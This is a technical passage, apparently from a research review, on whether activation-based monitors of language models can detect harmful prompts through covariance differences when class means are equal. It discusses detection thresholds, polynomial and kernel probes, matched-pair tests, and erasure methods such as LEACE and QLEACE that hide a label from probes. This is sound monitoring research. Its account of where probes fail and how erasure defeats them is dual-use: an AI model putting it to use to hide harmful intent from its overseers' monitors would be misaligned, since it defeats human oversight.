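Unequal variances help reveal a covariance difference in some directions but not in others. Baik and Silverstein's proof relies on a condition that also applies when background variances are unequal. A direction with variance α gets its own sample eigenvalue if the sum of t²/(α − t)² over all background directions is less than n, where t is the variance of each background direction. When every t is 1, this reduces to the threshold above. *Spiked sample covariance matrices with possibly multiple bulk components* (2017) covers backgrounds whose variances form several separate groups.

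Suppose that 50 of 2,048 directions have a background variance of 1 and the rest have 0.01. With 864 prompts, a direction from the first group becomes visible once its variance exceeds 1.24, about half the isotropic threshold of 2.54. A direction from the second group becomes visible only above about 2.6 times its background variance. Even if its variance rises ninefold, to 0.09, its eigenvalue is smaller than those of the 50 high-variance directions, so an investigator who looks only at the leading eigenvectors will miss it.

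Neuroscientists face the same problem when they look for the image features that make a neuron fire. They compare the covariance of the images shown before the neuron fired with the covariance of all the images shown. Natural images share one dominant pattern of variation because brightness is correlated across each image. *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* describes how such patterns can mask the feature that makes the neuron fire.

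Whitening with the true harmless covariance would remove the masking. But an ordinary estimate of that covariance can be inverted only if there are more harmless prompts than dimensions. Errors in the estimate also add to the noise, which raises the threshold above 1 + √(d/n).

### Shrinkage, projection and low-rank models

With fewer prompts than dimensions, a quadratic detector needs extra assumptions about the covariance. Each common assumption prevents the detector from finding some kind of difference.

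Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with (1 − ρ)S + ρT, where T is a simple matrix, such as a multiple of the identity, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The result has an inverse and is usually closer to the true covariance. But when T is a multiple of the identity, shrinkage changes only the eigenvalues and keeps the noisy eigenvectors. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* quotes Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone's remark that even a procedure with the best possible eigenvalues is "doomed" to use the sample's eigenvectors. With two samples of 300 prompts, there are at least 3,498 of 4,096 dimensions in which neither sample varies. In those dimensions, a shrunken estimate assigns each class a single variance, so the detector can detect a difference in overall scale but not in any particular direction.

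Projection keeps only the leading principal components. A covariance matrix for 50 components has 1,275 free entries, and with 300 prompts the isotropic threshold falls to 1 + √(50/300) = 1.41. However, the detector then misses any difference in the discarded low-variance directions.

A low-rank model assumes that the covariance is a multiple of the identity plus a few special directions. With ten special directions in 4,096 dimensions, it has about 41,000 free parameters, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance matrix. The model works badly if the difference is spread thinly over many directions. Suppose that harmful prompts have 10 per cent more variance in all 4,096 directions. No single direction stands out, but the squared length of an activation averages 4,096 for harmless prompts and 4,506 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 90 to 100. A cutoff on squared length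 would misclassify only about 1.6 per cent of prompts, and it could be set from few examples. Whether a dataset is large enough therefore depends on whether the assumed structure is right.

Another option is to assume sparsity. *Covariance-engaged Classification of Sets via Linear Programming* (Ren, Jung and Qiao, 2020) assumes that the inverse covariance matrices of the two classes differ in only a few entries. The number of examples its classifier needs then depends mainly on how many entries differ and only logarithmically on the dimension. Sparsity is a natural assumption when each coordinate is a meaningful measurement. It is harder to justify for the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special meaning, because a rotation can turn a difference in one entry into a difference in all of them.

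### Kernels and second moments

A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity between two activations, x and y. It equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, one for each activation. A kernel method fits a linear rule to those features without computing them explicitly.

The simplest quadratic kernel is the squared dot product, (xᵀy)². In two dimensions it expands to x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂², which is the dot product of (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same vector for y. In d dimensions, the features are the square of each coordinate and the product of each pair of coordinates.

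The average of these features over a class is its second-moment matrix M, the average of xxᵀ, which equals Σ + μμᵀ. The difference in means in this feature space is therefore M_U − M_S, which equals Σ_U − Σ_S if the original means are equal. A new prompt's score is its average similarity to harmful examples minus its average similarity to harmless ones. This equals xᵀ(M_U − M_S)x, which is quadratic in the activation. QDA uses the difference between the inverse covariances instead.

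The kernel reduces computation but not the number of examples needed. In isotropic noise, the error in the estimated difference in second moments has a squared length of about 2d(d + 1)/n, compared with 2d/n for ordinary means. With one direction at λ = 9, the true difference has a squared length of (9 − 1)² = 64. With 300 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 112,000, so the squared cosine between the true and estimated differences is 0.0006. Estimating the leading eigenvector gave 0.29 on the same problem because it requires finding only one direction, whereas the kernel estimate allows for any difference in second moments.

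A kernel can also test whether two batches come from the same distribution, by comparing the average similarity within the batches with the average similarity between them. The test's power depends on the kernel. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) compared several kernels on simulated curves, with as few as 25 curves per group, each recorded at 500 points. When the variance differed at one frequency, a kernel built to detect only covariance changes was the most powerful. A kernel designed to better detect mean shifts performed almost identically to the basic one. Samples this small can be enough because neighbouring points on a smooth curve are highly correlated, so the 500 points contain far fewer than 500 independent dimensions.

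Common general-purpose kernels, such as the Gaussian and exponential kernels, include features of every degree (linear, quadratic, cubic and so on), but in high dimensions they learn the low-degree ones first. If a kernel is a smooth function g of xᵀy/d, we can expand it as a power series in xᵀy/d. For two independent isotropic activations with d = 4,096 entries, xᵀy/d is typically about 1/√4,096 = 1/64, and its square is about 1/4,096. Ignoring the coefficients of g, the quadratic part therefore contributes about 64 times less to the similarity than the linear part. That contribution is also divided among about d²/2 quadratic features, so each one's share is tiny.

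Fitting the quadratic part takes on the order of d² examples, which is 16.8 million in 4,096 dimensions. On isotropic data with a few hundred prompts, a standard kernel behaves much like a linear method, so if it fails to separate the two classes when their means are equal, that is weak evidence that their covariances are equal too. Real activations may need far fewer examples because they have only a few high-variance directions.

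A kernel can also be designed to ignore differences in means. *Kernel spectral clustering of large dimensional data* (2015) studies kernels that depend on the distance between two points. In high dimensions, nearly all the squared distances, divided by the dimension d, are close to a single value τ, so only the kernel function's behaviour near τ matters. Choosing a function whose first derivative is zero at τ suppresses the response to differences in means but preserves the response to differences in covariance.

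### The average gradient outer product

A fitted predictor can show which directions matter even when it predicts poorly. Let f be the predictor and ∇f(x) its gradient, the vector of rates at which f(x) changes with each coordinate of x. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training examples. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive.

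For f(x) = x₁², the gradient is 2x₁ in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. If x₁ is symmetric around zero, the average gradient is zero because positive and negative values cancel. The AGOP averages 4x₁², which is never negative, so it still identifies the first coordinate. It can therefore find directions that matter only through their variance. For the QDA score, it finds both the directions in which harmful prompts spread more widely and those in which they cluster more tightly.

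Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved conditions under which this works for kernel ridge regression, which fits a kernel predictor with a penalty on its size. They assume the outcome is a polynomial of r directions plus noise, and aim to recover the subspace those directions span. Suppose the polynomial's terms up to degree p depend on all r directions. Then with n = d^(p+δ) examples, for some δ between 0 and 1, the top r eigenvectors of the AGOP span a subspace that converges to the true one as d grows.

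Predicting the outcome accurately can take far more data than finding the relevant directions. With the same n, the predictor learns only the terms up to degree p, and learning a polynomial of degree p* takes on the order of d^(p*) examples. For example, if the quadratic terms of a degree-4 polynomial already involve every relevant direction, finding those directions takes only somewhat more than d² examples, while predicting accurately takes about d⁴.

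The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability.
- The number of directions r and the degree of the polynomial stay fixed as d grows.
- The kernel is a function of xᵀy/d with non-negative power-series coefficients and some smoothness.
- No single coordinate carries too much of the relevant subspace.

Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments in 100 dimensions, with both ±1 and normal inputs. One target was z₁z₂ + ½(z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1), where z₁ and z₂ are positions along two hidden directions. It has no linear part, much like the earlier example of two classes with opposite correlations. As the sample grew, the AGOP found the two directions while the prediction error was still large. Five rounds of a recursive feature machine, which stretches the inputs along the directions the AGOP finds and refits the kernel, then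 improved both the directions and the predictions. They also tested hidden directions concentrated in about four coordinates each, which violates the last assumption. They concluded from the experiments that recovery works under broader conditions than the theorem covers.

The guarantee does not cover a few hundred prompts. If the class means are equal, the outcome has no linear part, so p is at least 2 and the guarantee requires more than d² examples, which is 4.2 million in 2,048 dimensions and 16.8 million in 4,096. That many examples are sufficient but may not be necessary. Activations also don't fit the theorem's assumptions, because their coordinates are dependent and take more than two values, and their distribution changes with the label. The theorem explains why the method can work, but it does not give a sample size for language models.

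### Classifying a batch of prompts

A detector can do much better if it has several activations known to come from the same class, a setting Ren and colleagues call set classification. For normally distributed classes, the best rule adds up the QDA scores of all the activations in the set. This is equivalent to using the set's mean and sample covariance, and a single prompt has no sample covariance.

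Classifying m independent prompts together along one direction with λ = 9 gives the same error rate as classifying one prompt along m such independent directions. The error rates in the previous section's table therefore apply here too, falling from 25.8 per cent for one prompt to 1.0 per cent for ten. Ren and colleagues proved that, in general, an upper bound on the error falls exponentially with the number of prompts.

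Averaging the activations first would lose this advantage. The average of m activations has 1/m of the original variance in both classes, so the ratio stays at 9 and the error at 25.8 per cent, however large the batch. A majority vote is better, but it discards the information about confidence in each score.

Ren and colleagues tested their classifier on images of cell nuclei from five normal and five cancerous sets of liver tissue. They used principal components to reduce each image from 36,864 numbers to 30, and the two classes showed no visible difference in means. With 16 test images per set, the classifier misclassified an average of 0.01 of the 10 sets, compared with 0.08 for a majority vote of QDA decisions and 3.13 for a support vector machine that used only the mean and variance of each variable. But the training and test images came from the same ten sets, so these results do not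 show how well the classifier would do on new patients.

A large batch lets a detector use weak differences, but the detector must first learn them from training examples. Ren and colleagues give a guarantee for inserting estimated covariances directly into the QDA formula. It requires the number of training examples to be much larger than d²/D², where D² measures the total difference between the classes.

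The batch must also contain reasonably independent examples. A monitor might pool several requests from one user or many token positions from one prompt, but activations at nearby positions share most of their context. Ren and colleagues found that their convergence rates stay similar when dependence between observations fades quickly, but change significantly when it persists over long distances. A hundred token positions from one prompt may provide much less information than a hundred separate prompts.

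## Do language models carry safety-relevant information beyond the mean?

In an ordinary chat model, harmful and harmless prompts differ in their mean activations, and a linear probe usually separates them well. If the covariances also hold useful information, a non-linear probe should do better on the same activations. In comparisons on several models not trained to hide the difference in means, non-linear probes scored about one point higher than linear ones on the largest benchmark, and gained or lost more on smaller ones. None of these comparisons shows that a difference in covariance caused the gains.

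### Polynomial probes

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds polynomial terms to a linear probe. The probe is applied to z, the average activation over all token positions in a prompt. The added terms are weighted squares of z's positions along 64 learned directions, weighted cubes along another 64, and so on up to fifth powers. The squared terms have the same form as the QDA score, but use 64 directions instead of thousands. In 4,096 dimensions, they have about 262,000 parameters, compared with 8.4 million for a full quadratic.

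They train one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so each new term can only correct the errors of a simpler probe. A monitor can stop as soon as the low-degree terms produce a confident classification. With suitable settings, stopping early in this way often matched the full polynomial's performance with little more compute than a linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get past safety filters. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The table gives test scores out of 100 at the layer that scored highest on validation data.

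| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Small neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B (base) | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.83, 0.04, 1.35 and 1.24 points. With 1,700 test prompts, each score has a sampling error of roughly one point, although comparing the two probes on the same prompts cancels part of it. Gains were larger for some kinds of harmful prompt, reaching 10 per cent in accuracy on some models. Adding more terms to the polynomial did not always help.

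Changing the data affected scores far more than changing the probe. Every probe scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on validation prompts drawn from the training set. In the Qwen model, the polynomial probe outscored the linear probe by 1.85 points on validation prompts but by only 0.04 on test prompts.

The bilinear probe's score is zᵀAᵀAz, the squared length of Az, where A is a learned matrix, and it has no linear term. The probe did about as well as the linear probe, but this does not show that the squares carry information beyond the mean. A quadratic score responds to second moments, which depend on the means as well as the covariances, so the bilinear probe could succeed even if both classes had the same covariance.

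### Kernel probes

In *Aggregate and conquer* (later retitled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) fitted a recursive feature machine to the last-token activations at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B. This kernel method repeatedly stretches its inputs along the directions that matter most to its predictions. They compared it with two linear probes, linear regression and logistic regression.

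When each method used its single best layer, the kernel probe had no consistent advantage:

- On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, its F1 was 3 points higher than that of the better linear probe for Llama 8B and 12 points higher for Llama 70B. The two tied for Gemma.
- On ToxicChat, a benchmark for toxic content, it was 5 to 8 points worse in all three models.
- On TruthGen, which contains truthful and untruthful answers, the difference was at most 1 point.
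- On four hallucination tasks with Llama 8B, it lost by 1 point on one and won by 1 to 5 points on the others.

How a probe is fitted can matter more than whether it is linear. For Llama 8B on AgentHarm, linear regression scored 0.783 and logistic regression 0.564, a gap of 0.219. The kernel probe beat linear regression by 0.031.

Beaglehole and colleagues got better results by combining layers. They took the most important directions from each layer's kernel probe, projected the activations onto them, and trained a final predictor on the projections from all layers. On AgentHarm, the best detectors for Llama 8B and Gemma used linear regression as the final predictor, with F1 scores of 0.815 and 0.788. For Llama 70B, the same design scored 0.847, just below the best score of 0.850.

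These detectors are linear in the activations, since they take a weighted sum of positions along fixed directions. If the class means had been equal at every layer, linear regression could not have beaten a constant guess in expected squared error. The kernel helped find good directions for a linear rule, so the detectors' success is not evidence of a covariance signal.

The *AlignTree* detector combines a refusal direction with classifiers that use a radial kernel, which measures the similarity of two activations by the distance between them. Radial kernels respond to differences in means as well as in spread, so the detector's accuracy does not show how much the covariance contributes.

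### The argument for degree two

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to try quadratic probes next after linear ones. The argument starts with a model's last step, which applies a linear map to the final activation to score each possible next token. If we stretch, rotate or shift these activations and adjust the last step to compensate, the outputs stay the same.

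Lee and Kondor proved a converse. If two models with final activations of the same dimension give identical scores on every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. When the last step adds a constant for each token, the map may also include a shift. The proof assumes that the activations span the whole space and that the last step discards no direction.

They conclude that if a family of probes can compute a score in one of these equivalent coordinate systems, it should be able to compute the same score in any other. They also require the family to be simple, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. Otherwise a probe might succeed because of its own capacity to learn rather than because of what the activations contain.

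The only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, apart from the trivial family that contains only the zero function. Constants have degree 0, linear probes with an intercept have degree at most 1, and full quadratic probes at most 2. A probe that uses the square of each coordinate but not their products does not qualify, because a rotation turns squares into products.

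Lee and Kondor tested this on artificial data in 64 dimensions. After a change of coordinates, they could rewrite a full quadratic probe and change its predictions by at most about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to 50 chosen products and squares did far worse than always predicting the average.

The argument holds exactly only for the final layer. Lee and Kondor note that middle layers, where researchers often look for refusal, may have other symmetries. The argument also does not imply that models store safety information in quadratic form.

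Some labels do require a quadratic probe. In one of Lee and Kondor's examples, two hidden variables are each +1 or −1, and the probe has to tell whether they are equal. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, and a quadratic probe had 1.000. This is an extreme case of the earlier example, in which two coordinates had opposite correlations in the two classes. Here both variables average zero in each class, but their correlation is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they are not.

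Subject-verb agreement is a similar case in real models. A subject and verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement depends on the product of two features. Lee and Kondor took activations from three small Pythia language models, computed 30 linear probe scores for the subject and 30 for the verb, and trained further probes on these 60 scores to detect agreement. Linear probes had AUCs of 0.733 to 0.755, while probes with one product of two linear functions had AUCs of 0.901 to 0.955. Full quadratic probes reached 0.819 to 0.872 because they overfitted the training data.

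Lee and Kondor found the same pattern with a safety label that marks a response as a mistake if it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear probe on scores for risk and refusal had an AUC of 0.906, and adding the product of the two scores raised it to 0.976. The label is defined by the interaction between risk and refusal, so this result does not imply that the harmfulness of a prompt alone has a quadratic form.

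The quadratic terms did not help detect a simpler property, whether a word is singular or plural. In a 512-dimensional Pythia model, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.919 and a full quadratic probe had 0.917. The linear probe took 38 seconds to train and the quadratic one took 44 minutes. At 768 dimensions, the quadratic probe had 296,065 parameters, and Lee and Kondor could not train it within their computing budget.

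Reducing the activations to 64 principal components made a quadratic probe computationally feasible, but it did worse than the linear probe on the full activations. With 1,024-dimensional activations, its balanced accuracy was 0.855, compared with 0.929 for the linear probe. The quadratic probe still had linear terms, so it probably did worse because the discarded components contained useful information. Low-rank probes, such as the polynomials of Oldfield and colleagues, avoid this problem because they learn their directions from the full activations.

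### Covariance or just a curved boundary?

When a quadratic probe beats a linear one, the best boundary between the classes is probably curved. A curved boundary implies that the classes' covariances differ if both classes are normally distributed, but not otherwise.

A quadratic rule can separate harmful from harmless prompts better than a single cutoff even when the two classes have equal covariances. Suppose that half of the harmless prompts lie at −1 along some direction and half at +1, while 80 per cent of the harmful prompts lie at 0 and 20 per cent at 2.5. The means are 0 and 0.5, and both variances are 1. If the classes are equally common, the best single cutoff is right 75 per cent of the time, while a quadratic rule that labels a prompt harmful when it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 is right 90 per cent of the time.

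The comparisons by Oldfield, Beaglehole and their colleagues all left the difference in means in place, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. Probing after equalising the means can tell the explanations apart.

The simplest way to equalise the means is to subtract from each activation the mean of its class. This preserves both covariances, but it needs every prompt's label, so it can be used only in experiments. A linear erasure method such as LEACE instead applies the same map to every activation. It needs no labels for new prompts, but it also removes any difference in spread along the direction it erases.

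The next step is to fit a linear probe and check that it does no better than a constant guess on new prompts, because errors in the estimated means can leave a small gap between the classes. If it does no better, any advantage of a quadratic probe must come from something other than the means.

Whether a quadratic probe shows that the extra information is in the covariance depends on how the probe is scored. In the example, after the class means are subtracted, the harmful prompts are at −0.5 and 2 and the harmless ones at −1 and +1. The two classes have equal variances, but a rule based on distance from zero still classifies 90 per cent of prompts correctly. Accuracy and AUC can therefore be high without any difference in covariance.

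Cross-entropy avoids this problem. By Quirke and Belrose's theorem, if the means are equal and a quadratic probe reliably has lower cross-entropy than a constant guess on new prompts, the covariances must differ.

A negative result is informative only if the dataset is large enough, and WildGuardMix might be. If half of the prompts Oldfield and colleagues trained on are harmful, the isotropic formula gives a smallest visible variance ratio of about 1.3 in 4,096 dimensions.

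The covariance signal could be large even though it adds little accuracy on undefended models, because a linear probe may already classify correctly most of the prompts that a covariance detector would catch. For example, a single direction with a variance ratio of 9 classifies 74 per cent of prompts correctly by itself. But if the means are also four standard deviations apart, LDA misclassifies only 2.3 per cent of prompts, so adding the covariance signal can improve accuracy by at most 2.3 points. The same signal could improve accuracy much more after a defence has removed the difference in means.

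### Same topic, different request

Even when the means are equal, the probe may detect the topic of a prompt instead of its harmfulness. Researchers often take harmful prompts from one collection, with many requests about hacking or weapons, and harmless prompts from another, with requests about everyday tasks. A probe that separates the two by topic may flag a legitimate question about malware and miss a harmful request on a topic absent from its training data.

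Topics can affect the covariance as well as the mean. The covariance of a class is the average covariance within its topics plus the covariance of the topic means. Two classes with different mixes of topics can therefore have different covariances even if the model represents nothing about harm.

Suppose that all the harmful prompts are about hacking and are centred on 0 along some direction. Half of the harmless prompts are about cooking, centred on −3, and half are about sport, centred on +3. Each topic has a standard deviation of 1. Both classes have mean 0, but the variance is 1 for the harmful prompts and 10 for the harmless ones. Scoring prompts by how close they are to 0 gives an AUC of 0.97. But this score only detects the topic of hacking, so it would also flag a harmless question about hacking.

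A classifier can do well on some benchmarks using only individual words. Lee and Kondor trained one on word frequencies, without a model's activations. It detected jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) in ToxicChat with an AUC of 0.98. When they removed every test prompt that contained any of the 50 most predictive words, no jailbreaks were left.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. One request might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. The main test used 70 pairs, and three further sets brought the total to 450.

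Schwarz first trained probes on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The simplest probe scored each prompt along the difference in means. Across five models, its AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 on other AdvBench requests and harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the 70 matched pairs.

The cutoffs chosen on the original data also failed on the pairs. The probes caught 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests but flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones. They had flagged at most 1.2 per cent of the harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, so doing well on those prompts did not guarantee doing well on legitimate requests about a dangerous topic.

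Schwarz also trained logistic regression and a classifier with a radial kernel. The table gives their AUCs on the 70 pairs. For the last two columns, which cover three of the models, Schwarz trained the probes on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others.

| Model | Difference in means | Logistic | Radial kernel | Logistic, trained on pairs | Radial kernel, trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
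| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 0.799 | 0.726 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.751 | 0.834 | 0.783 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.812 | 0.893 | 0.740 | 0.986 | 0.980 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.803 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.860 | 0.874 | 0.764 | not tested | not tested |

The radial kernel did worse than logistic regression in every model, by 5 to 15 points when trained on the original data and by less than 1 point when trained on pairs. In this test, the more flexible probe was no better at distinguishing harm from topic. Probes trained on pairs separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even in the Llama model and the smaller Qwen model, which were abliterated versions.

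A probe that scores well after training on matched pairs of requests may be detecting their wording rather than harmfulness. A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUC of 0.535 on the pairs when trained on the original data, but 0.955 when trained on pairs. For the three models Schwarz tested, adding activations to a text-based classifier did not measurably improve it.

The best probe that Schwarz did not train on the pairs whitened the activations and then compared the class means. Schwarz fitted it to 3,008 other labelled requests, and its AUC on the 70 pairs was 0.945 to 0.974. With a cutoff chosen on separate data, it flagged 94 to 97 per cent of the harmful requests and 16 to 26 per cent of the harmless ones. The training data, prompt format and way of combining token positions had also changed, so whitening may not be the only reason for the improvement.

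This probe is a form of LDA, because it uses one covariance matrix for both classes. Schwarz's "local covariance" probe estimates the covariance from training examples near each prompt, but it also assumes the two classes share that covariance. Neither probe tests whether harmful and harmless requests have different covariances.

The matched pairs are also too few to test that question well. When Schwarz trained on pairs, each round used about 56 of the 70. Under the isotropic formula, with 56 prompts per class in 4,096 dimensions, a direction becomes visible only if its variance ratio exceeds about 9.6. Using all 450 pairs would lower the threshold only to 4.0.

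## Can covariance information be erased from a representation?

Researchers developed most concept erasure methods to make models fairer, for example by hiding a person's gender in a model's representation of their biography while keeping their profession readable. The same mathematics applies to any label, including whether a prompt is harmful.

A difference in covariance is harder to erase than a difference in means, which requires removing only one dimension. A method that is given the label of every example can erase the covariance difference exactly, but it may leave new traces of the label in the data. A linear method that is not given the labels may have to discard much of the representation space.

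### Erasing a difference in means

*LEACE* proved that linear guardedness is equivalent to equal class means, so a linear map P guards a two-class label exactly when it sends the difference in means to zero. Of the many maps that do this, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) moves the activations by the smallest mean squared distance. It whitens the activations with their overall covariance, deletes the difference in means, and then reverses the whitening.

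LEACE can move activations much less than deleting the direction between the class means does. In an earlier example, two classes had means 0.2 apart on each of two axes, with standard deviations of 2 on the first axis and 0.04 on the second. If the classes are equally common, deleting that direction moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 2.02, half of their total variance, while LEACE moves them by only 0.023. Nearly all the linear information about class is on the second axis, where the activations hardly vary, so a small shift is enough to remove it.

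The guarantee covers only the expected convex loss of linear predictors. As earlier examples showed, a single cutoff, a linear ranking or a non-linear rule can still separate the classes better than chance.

A neural network can also turn a difference in spread into a difference in means. For example, networks often replace negative numbers with zero. Applying this operation to two bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, changes their means to 0.40 and 1.20. Equal means at one layer therefore do not guarantee equal means at the next. *LEACE* deals with this by applying the eraser at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

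Even for linear predictors, the guarantee holds only on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that an optimal linear probe fitted to the same data has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this score provides no evidence about new examples.

Equal overall means can also hide differences within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* studied chest X-rays in which chest tubes were strongly associated with collapsed lungs. After LEACE erased the tube label, an attacker who looked at all the patients together was worse at detecting the tube than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

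The paper proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the two labels are associated. Suppose that within each diagnosis, patients with and without a tube have the same mean. The overall mean for each tube group is a weighted average of the two diagnosis means. The two groups contain different proportions of each diagnosis, so their overall means can be equal only if the diagnosis means are equal. In that case, no linear predictor can predict the diagnosis either.

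Harmfulness and topic are associated in the same way. If harmful prompts are more often about hacking, an eraser that gives harmful and harmless prompts the same overall mean and keeps the topic linearly readable must leave a difference between their means within at least one topic.

### Equalising covariances when the labels are known

Quirke and Belrose's theorem covers polynomials of any degree. A polynomial is a weighted sum of products of coordinates, so the argument for linear predictors still holds when the averages of those products replace the means. A label is guarded against all polynomials of degree N under cross-entropy loss only if the classes have equal moments of every order up to N. For N = 3 in 4,096 dimensions, these include 11.5 billion distinct third-order moments.

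Quadratic LEACE, or QLEACE, matches the first two orders. It gives every class the same mean and covariance, and chooses the shared values that move the data as little as possible. This is a problem in optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. For class i, with mean m_i and covariance Σ_i, the solution is

T_i(x) = A_i(x − m_i) + m̄, where A_i = Σ_i^(−1/2) (Σ_i^(1/2) Σ̄ Σ_i^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_i^(−1/2)

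Here m̄ is the average of the class means, weighted by class frequency, and Σ̄ is the shared covariance. In one dimension, the shared standard deviation is the weighted average of the classes' standard deviations.

For the two bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the target standard deviation is therefore 2 if the classes are equally common. QLEACE doubles the harmless positions and multiplies the harmful ones by 2/3, which moves points by a mean squared distance of 1. Moving every point to the centre would give a mean squared distance of 5.

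QLEACE moves a prompt at 1.5 to 3 if it is harmless and to 1 if it is harmful, so applying it requires knowing the label. It can therefore edit a labelled dataset but not new prompts whose labels are unknown. It also needs more examples per class than dimensions, because each class's covariance matrix must have full rank.

If both classes are Gaussian, QLEACE makes their distributions identical. Otherwise it can add information about the label. If all positions in the example were whole numbers, the edit would turn the harmless ones into even numbers and the harmful ones into multiples of 2/3. The means and variances would match, but a value of 4/3 could only have come from a harmful prompt.

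### Backfiring

Quirke and Belrose tested what happens when image classifiers train on erased data. They edited three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and Street View House Numbers, and trained several kinds of network on them from scratch. They measured how hard the data were to learn by the area under the learning curve, which plots the loss on held-out images against the number of training images. A larger area means slower learning.

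LEACE slowed learning in every kind of network. QLEACE slowed it further in simple feedforward networks, but not consistently in two modern architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2. On CIFAR-10, the loss of these networks stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then fell sharply and ended lower than that of networks trained on unedited images, which Quirke and Belrose call "backfiring".

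Their explanation is that the edit itself marks the classes. Pixel values have a fixed range, so all images lie inside one high-dimensional cube. QLEACE stretches and tilts this cube differently for each class, and a sufficiently expressive network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes. QLEACE also backfired on CIFARNet with simple networks of two or three layers.

The table gives the area under the learning curve on CIFAR-10, with every pixel coordinate rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The last two columns give results for methods that approximate quadratic erasure.

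| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE | Label-free approximation | Gradient-based approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 | 10.02 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 | 5.37 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 | 9.29 |

QLEACE cut the area by two-thirds for ConvNeXt. Swin networks also reached a lower final loss in the main experiments, but their loss stayed high for so long that the area still increased.

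The gradient-based method edits the images directly until the class means and covariances nearly agree, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. It did not backfire, but it produces only an edited dataset, not a map that can be applied to new images. People could still easily recognise the edited images, so nearly matching the means and covariances left plenty of information about the class.

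The label-free approximation applies the same map to every image, so its output depends only on the image and cannot contain added information about the label. Yet ConvNeXt and Swin networks learned faster with this method than with LEACE alone, which is its first step. Learning speed is therefore an imperfect measure of how much information an eraser has removed. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing high-variance directions had made training easier, as data augmentation does, but a follow-up test was inconclusive. They concluded that known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable and urged caution in using them.

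### The price of not seeing the label

Basic linear algebra limits what an eraser can do if it applies the same linear map to every activation. Let M = Σ_U − Σ_S be the harmful covariance minus the harmless one, with p positive and q negative eigenvalues. A linear map P turns a covariance Σ into PΣPᵀ, so it makes the two covariances equal exactly when PMPᵀ = 0.

If P keeps r of the d dimensions, its output depends only on an activation's component in some r-dimensional subspace R. The condition PMPᵀ = 0 means that vᵀMv = 0 for every v in R, so the two classes have the same variance along every direction that P keeps.

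The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span a p-dimensional subspace, in which vᵀMv is positive for every non-zero v. This subspace and R can therefore share only the zero vector, which is possible only if r + p is at most d. The same argument for the negative eigenvalues shows that r + q is at most d. Hence

r ≤ d − max(p, q)

The eraser must give up at least max(p, q) dimensions. If the means also differ, equalising them can cost one more.

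The bound is exact because eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues can be paired with eigenvectors with negative ones. Along a suitably weighted sum of each pair, the extra variance from one cancels the missing variance from the other, so the eraser can keep that direction. With pairing, the eraser removes min(p, q) fewer directions than the p + q in which the covariances differ.

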